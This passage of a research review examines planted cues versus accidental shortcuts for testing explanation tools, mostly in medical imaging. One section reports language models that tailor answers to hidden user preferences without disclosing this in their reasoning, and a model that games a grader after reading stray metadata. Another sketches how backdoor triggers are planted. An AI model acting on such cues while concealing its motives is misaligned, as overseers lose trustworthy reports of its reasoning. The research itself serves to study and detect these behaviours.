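Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, did not produce a similar habit when they appeared on maths questions in training. Accuracy rose on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths ones, so Yang and colleagues propose that a model learns to link a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning mattered too, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they put the code cues on the factual questions instead. The proposal about competence is still only a plausible guess, because they tested just two tasks and two tools. It would be more convincing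 if the code cues began to work once the model had trained for long enough to improve at maths.

The effect fell to 0.3 points or less when the model was penalised for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Unlike penalising planted words, this does not require knowing the cue. But the published results cover only maths questions, and they would look just as good if the model had stopped searching altogether.

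### Where the cue appears and whether the model suspects a test

Experimenters who plant a cue for a language model know what the cue is and can run the same input without it, as they can with marked images. But the cue no longer has a fixed location. A program can check whether a heatmap peaks on a marked square, but a page of reasoning has to be interpreted, usually by another language model.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) show that the location of the cue matters a great deal. They gave 15 models questions with two defensible sides, along with a cue about which side the user preferred. They put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved email, and used the same wording in both places. The cue either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material. They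 then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

In all 15 models, answers that followed the preference came with such a record less often when the cue was in a tool result or the model had to infer it than when the cue was in a message. The difference between message and tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference.

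Part of the difference could come from answers that the cue did not influence. There are only two sides, so a model that picks one regardless of the cue will match it about half the time, and the overall rate of matching was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But a model that takes a side when the cue is present may still be doing so for other reasons, in which case it has no tailoring to report. Comparing how often each model took a given side under the two opposite cues would show how much of the matching was coincidence.

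OpenAI measures how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what a grader wants, rather than relying on what the model writes. In one test, a model from late in a training run had to produce a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Its reasoning showed its motive in this case, but OpenAI considers such statements a poor systematic measure, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

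Unlike a classifier of cars and cats, a language model can suspect that a planted cue is part of an experiment. Gema and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for suspicion of a test. When the user's message stated a preference, it appeared in 14.1% of responses from Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% from Inkling, while 11 of the 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. Removing those responses narrowed the difference between the message and tool-result conditions by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any model. This filter catches only suspicion that a model writes down, so it depends on the same kind of disclosure that the experiment found unreliable.

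## How well does a planted marker stand in for shortcuts that arise by accident?

Testing an explanation tool on a planted white square is useful only if the result predicts how well the tool will handle accidental cues. Accidental cues often correlate less strongly with the label, are harder to see, have no fixed location, occur several at a time, or come with a different kind of picture. Each difference can make a tool look better or worse in the test than it would be in use. Medical images provide many of the best-measured cases, because hospitals keep records of how they took each picture.

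### How closely the cue follows the label

Accidental cues seldom predict the label perfectly, as many planted markers do, but they can still be very strong. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. In that dataset, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most Mount Sinai X-rays showed no pneumonia, but the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high there as at the NIH. In Clark and colleagues' tied training set, the odds of "dog" were 16 times as high with the watermark as without it.

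Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on a test set from both hospitals. A network trained on X-rays from both scored 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 among the NIH ones. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They selected 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but changed how the cases were split between the hospitals.

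| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with X-ray direction, the cue here is natural and only its link to the label is planted. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores are imprecise, but the direction of the result is clear.

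When a planted marker is perfectly tied to a class, the classifier usually relies on it heavily, which gives an explanation tool a stronger signal to find than it would have in practice. The perfect tie can also make a tool look worse, since a map may lose points for correctly highlighting the empty corner of an unmarked picture. The concept tool in *Hide and Seek* went wrong mainly when the shortcut rate reached 100%, which may never happen in real data.

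### Cues that are hard to see or have no location

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One of its cues was much like a planted marker: a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. For NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in its last feature maps each identified the hospital with at least 95% probability. Each cell draws on an area of the picture much larger than itself, so this count probably overstates the number of separate places that hold a cue. Even so, a heatmap with a single peak would have been misleading, because the cues were not confined to one place.

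A network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's machines stored them with inverted colours. That cue is plainly visible, but it covers the whole image, and the researchers had not thought to look for it.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied a cue that has no location in the picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture and carry things like shading, while high-frequency patterns carry fine detail. Fine detail should matter most in pictures of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, but the networks got much of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers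 removed these frequencies from both training and test pictures and trained again, accuracy on pictures from the same source rose by up to 10%, and for tissue samples it rose from 84% to 88%.

A short calculation shows why a heatmap can't point to such a cue. Suppose a score depends only on average brightness, the lowest frequency of all. With $N$ pixels of brightness $x_i$,

$$S = \frac{c}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{c}{N}.$$

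Every pixel has the same gradient, so the map is flat. The map is correct, but an examiner looking for a peak would learn nothing from it. If the score instead depends on the slowest left-to-right wave, the gradient in column $j$ (counting from zero) of a picture $W$ pixels wide is proportional to $\cos(\pi(j+\tfrac12)/W)$. This gradient is largest in magnitude at the left and right edges and near zero in the middle, so the map could lead an examiner to suspect something at the borders.

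The gain in accuracy is not conclusive evidence of a shortcut, because removing slow changes in brightness may simply make the rest of the picture easier to learn from. Şirin and colleagues report a larger gain, up to 40%, on pictures with artificial fog, but they added the fog before removing the low frequencies. Fog is mostly low-frequency, so part of that gain probably comes from removing the fog itself. On CIFAR-10, which many of the planted-marker experiments use, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6%. Experiments on CIFAR-10 may therefore be of little use for understanding cues of this kind.

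A test with a white square favours tools that locate a cue within an image. It underrates tools that rank training pictures or test for concepts, which could still reveal a change in brightness or scanner. Some accidental cues do have a location, though, such as the ink that doctors draw beside suspicious moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 moles with and without violet ink and gave the pictures to a network approved for medical use in Europe. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink and 45.8% of the same moles with it. Gradient heatmaps highlighted the ink. The researchers already suspected the ink, so this success, like the one on Birchfield's marked images, involved a known, visible cue.

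### Many cues at once

A hospital or a scanner can give a classifier many cues at once. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture, and trained networks to predict 20 things from the image. The networks could predict all 20 to some degree, with an AUROC of 1.00 for identifying the scanner model and 0.78 for detecting a fracture.

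Because the researchers could not remove the scanner's traces from an X-ray, they chose test X-rays without fractures to match those with fractures, first on the patient's age and sex and then on more and more of the recorded variables.

| Variables matched | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

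After full matching, the network did no better than guessing. It had apparently detected the kind of patient and visit, and hardly anything of the fracture itself. Matching shows that the patient and visit variables mattered together, but not how much the network relied on each. The perfect score for identifying the scanner model also doesn't prove that the fracture network used the scanner, because a different network produced that score.

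Such cues can be present without a network relying on them. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip-fracture network, which scored 0.99 both before and after full matching. This result is reassuring, but the test was less thorough because they had fewer recorded variables to match.

Removing known cues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes an attempt to do this for networks that separate COVID-19 from pneumonia. The researchers avoided large age differences between the groups and low-resolution copies of the X-rays, and they cropped the images to the lungs. The networks still used differences between the data sources. One possible source of these differences is a machine that a hospital keeps for its COVID-19 ward. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports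 that taking all the training data from one region doesn't solve the problem either, since the networks still did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset for studying several cues under controlled conditions. Each picture has a car in the middle, a background, and an object to one side, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

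They tried several repairs, including one that gives extra weight to the group of pictures with the worst results. That method needs the cues to be labeled, so they supplied labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues did not match the car, compared with accuracy on pictures with the same mix of cues as in training.

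| Training | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Repair with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Repair with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Repair with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In ordinary training, the two cues' separate losses add up to 26.5 points, but their joint loss is 69.2, so testing one cue at a time would have badly underestimated the problem. After a repair for one cue, the loss from the other more than doubled, which Li and colleagues describe as increased reliance on the remaining cue. They found similar trade-offs on ImageNet, where training on pictures with altered textures made a network more dependent on the "carton" watermark.

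The theory in *Peel, Don't Whack* offers a different reading. In its linear model, each cue $j$ has a strength $s_j$ and the intended feature has a strength $s_c$. The model is right on a picture when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums leave out any cue that training has neutralised. Say the intended feature has strength 2, the background 4 and the object 3. If only the object disagrees, the total is $2+4-3=3$ and the answer is right. Neutralise the background and the total is $2-3=-1$, so the answer is wrong. Yet the object's strength is still 3. The model lost the support of a background that happened to agree, and its reliance on the object never grew.

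If both cues disagree, the total improves from −5 to −1. That fits UrbanCars, where each repair for a single cue increased the loss from the other cue but reduced the joint loss. The experimenters also tested the idea on photographs of birds with a background and a watermark as cues. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark disagreed, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Editing one cue both before and after the repair, and comparing how much the score changes each time, would show whether reliance on that cue has grown, which a drop in accuracy can't show.

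With eight planted cues, editing one cue at a time and counting changed answers revealed none of them in three of five training runs, because the remaining cues kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in the classifier's score revealed all eight. The spurious score counts only changed answers, so it could miss accidental cues in the same way.

A single marker is easy for an explanation tool to find because it can attract most of the importance in a map. If twenty weak cues share the importance, none may stand out. A test that counts only the planted marker can also underrate a tool, because it penalizes the tool for correctly highlighting a second cue that the experimenter didn't know about.

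### When the cue comes with a different kind of picture

An experimenter can put a square on cars regardless of what else the photograph shows, but accidental cues are often less independent of the rest of the picture. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, used skin pictures like those of Le and colleagues, in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign moles. When they pasted patches onto pictures of malignant moles, the share of those moles that their network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

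They also used a second network to paint skin over the patches in the training pictures, then trained a new classifier on the result. This classifier had never seen a patch, but pasting one in still lowered its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. Painting skin over the same places had no such effect, so the patch wasn't hiding anything important. The rate may have fallen because the patch was unfamiliar. Much of the first drop may therefore not come from the link between patches and benign moles.

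The new classifier also correctly classified 99.3% of the benign moles whose patches had been replaced with painted skin, but only 58.6% of the benign moles that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to appear beside moles that are easier to recognise as benign. Pictures with patches may also come from a clinic or camera with other telltale features. The painted skin, which appeared only in benign training pictures, seems to explain little of the gap, since painting over random places in pictures of benign moles without patches raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 63.2%.

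A heatmap that gives the patch little importance in such a picture might be right, because the mole alone would have been enough for the classification. Someone who assumes the heatmap should highlight the patch would count this as a miss. Placing a marker at random avoids this problem, which is one of the better reasons to plant cues. The ink study also avoided it, by photographing the same moles twice.

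### How a marker differs from a backdoor trigger

A planted marker may look exactly like a backdoor trigger, such as a small grey patch, but the two have different purposes. An attacker wants the model to work normally on clean pictures, so that users don't become suspicious, and to give an answer of the attacker's choice when the trigger appears. An experimenter plants a marker to produce a model with a known fault and publishes what the fault is, whereas accidental cues arise without anyone intending them.

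Planted markers also differ statistically from accidental shortcuts. In a typical attack on, say, 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes, someone adds a patch to 500 pictures of other things and relabels them "airplane". The patch now predicts "airplane" perfectly, but only 500 of the 5,500 pictures with that label have it. A model that recognises airplanes by their shape gets the other 5,000 right and the 500 relabelled ones wrong. To fit those 500, it has to learn the patch or memorise the pictures, so learning the patch lowers the training loss.

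If the experimenter instead puts the patch on all 5,000 real airplanes, both rules fit every picture and neither gives a lower loss. Removing the patch restores the right answer in the attacked model, but it may cause this model to classify an airplane as something else.

Relabelled pictures also stand out from the rest of their class, which is why the outlier detector in Anders and colleagues' experiment found the backdoor and missed the marker. Some attackers leave the labels correct, which makes their backdoors more like markers. Some tests of explanation tools also resemble backdoors. Bastings and colleagues let invented words determine the label whatever the review said, and accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Their rankings may be a better guide to which tools find triggers than to which find accidental cues.

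### The case for planting, and a fully synthetic alternative

Despite these differences, planted markers have an advantage, because researchers rarely know which shortcut a model has learned from medical data. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation was that they couldn't fully assess which factors explained the differences between hospitals. With a planted marker, the experimenter knows the cue, can confirm by editing that the model relies on it, and can change its size or frequency while leaving everything else alone. A hospital couldn't provide versions of its archive that differ only in the scanner. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat, as Zhou and colleagues did with 100 networks.

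The main objection is that the usual markers are bright, local and sharp-edged, so a test may reward tools for finding bright, local patches. In Kuturin and colleagues' comparison, an edge map that ignored the model did well at locating the marker. Methods for finding accidental cues can also be biased towards local patches. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, searched street scenes for things that a network mistakes for cars. They used a stand-in network that scores each 17-by-17-pixel patch separately, took the patches with the highest "car" scores that contained no car, and pasted them into other positions to test the original network. The search found rubbish bins and kerbs, but it could not have found a cue such as fog or camera type, because no single patch contains one.

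Generating the whole picture is one way to keep the answer key without depending on a conspicuous square. *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses 50,500 generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program tests how much a part matters by redrawing the same bird without it and measuring how far the model's score falls. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the redrawn birds resemble pictures the model was trained on. This avoids a problem with the pasted skin patches.

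One of the checks uses the fact that a few parts can be enough to identify a species. If $P$ is the set of parts that an explanation marks as important and $P'_i$ are the sets that would be sufficient, the score for a picture is

$$\max_i \frac{|P\cap P'_i|}{|P'_i|}.$$

If the beak and tail together are sufficient and no other set fits better, an explanation that marks the tail and wings scores 0.5. One that marked every part would score 1, so a separate check penalises marking irrelevant parts.

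The answer key still assumes that the model processes each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge needn't be true. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, removing one changes little, so both look unimportant. Single edits missed the redundant cues above for the same reason. The parts are also features the model is meant to use, and the random background objects in the pictures aren't tied to a species, so a good score on the birds is not direct evidence that a tool can find a shortcut. Tying a background object to one species would create a marked training set with very clean edits.

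### Does success on planted cues carry over?

Little direct evidence shows whether the tools that do best on planted cues also do best on accidental ones. Results don't carry over reliably from one planted cue to another. The tools that Adebayo and colleagues tested could find a hospital tag or stripes but did badly on a blurred background, and SHAP found the hospital tag in Sun and colleagues' X-rays but not the bright lines. If a tool's rank changes between a tag and a line, its rank on a tag is a weak guide to how well it will detect an accidental cue, such as one left by a scanner.

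The nearest comparison comes from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which tested methods for reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut at different strengths of association between the shortcut and the label. On artificial data made from handwritten digits, the methods gave no substantial benefit until the association exceeded 85%, and most improved AUROC by about 5 to 10 points at 95%. On real chest X-rays, the gains varied more, with no such clear pattern. This difference is a reason for caution about artificial data, but it doesn't show whether heatmaps also perform differently on artificial and real data.

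Known successes with accidental cues, such as the copyright tag and the ink, are also a biased sample. Tools and people both find visible, local cues most easily, and the sample leaves out cues that every tool missed. Success on the known cases therefore probably overstates how well the tools work on other accidental cues.

Researchers could test this directly with cues that people can add and remove, such as ink on skin. They could take a network that relies on the ink, confirm that reliance using pairs of photographs with and without it, and rank a dozen explanation tools by how well they reveal it. They could then rank the same tools on networks trained with a planted square, and repeat the comparison for other natural cues, including some that have no specific location in the image. If the rankings agreed, planted markers would be an easy substitute for natural cues. If they agreed only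 for ink and tags, results from white squares would apply to visible, local cues and little else.
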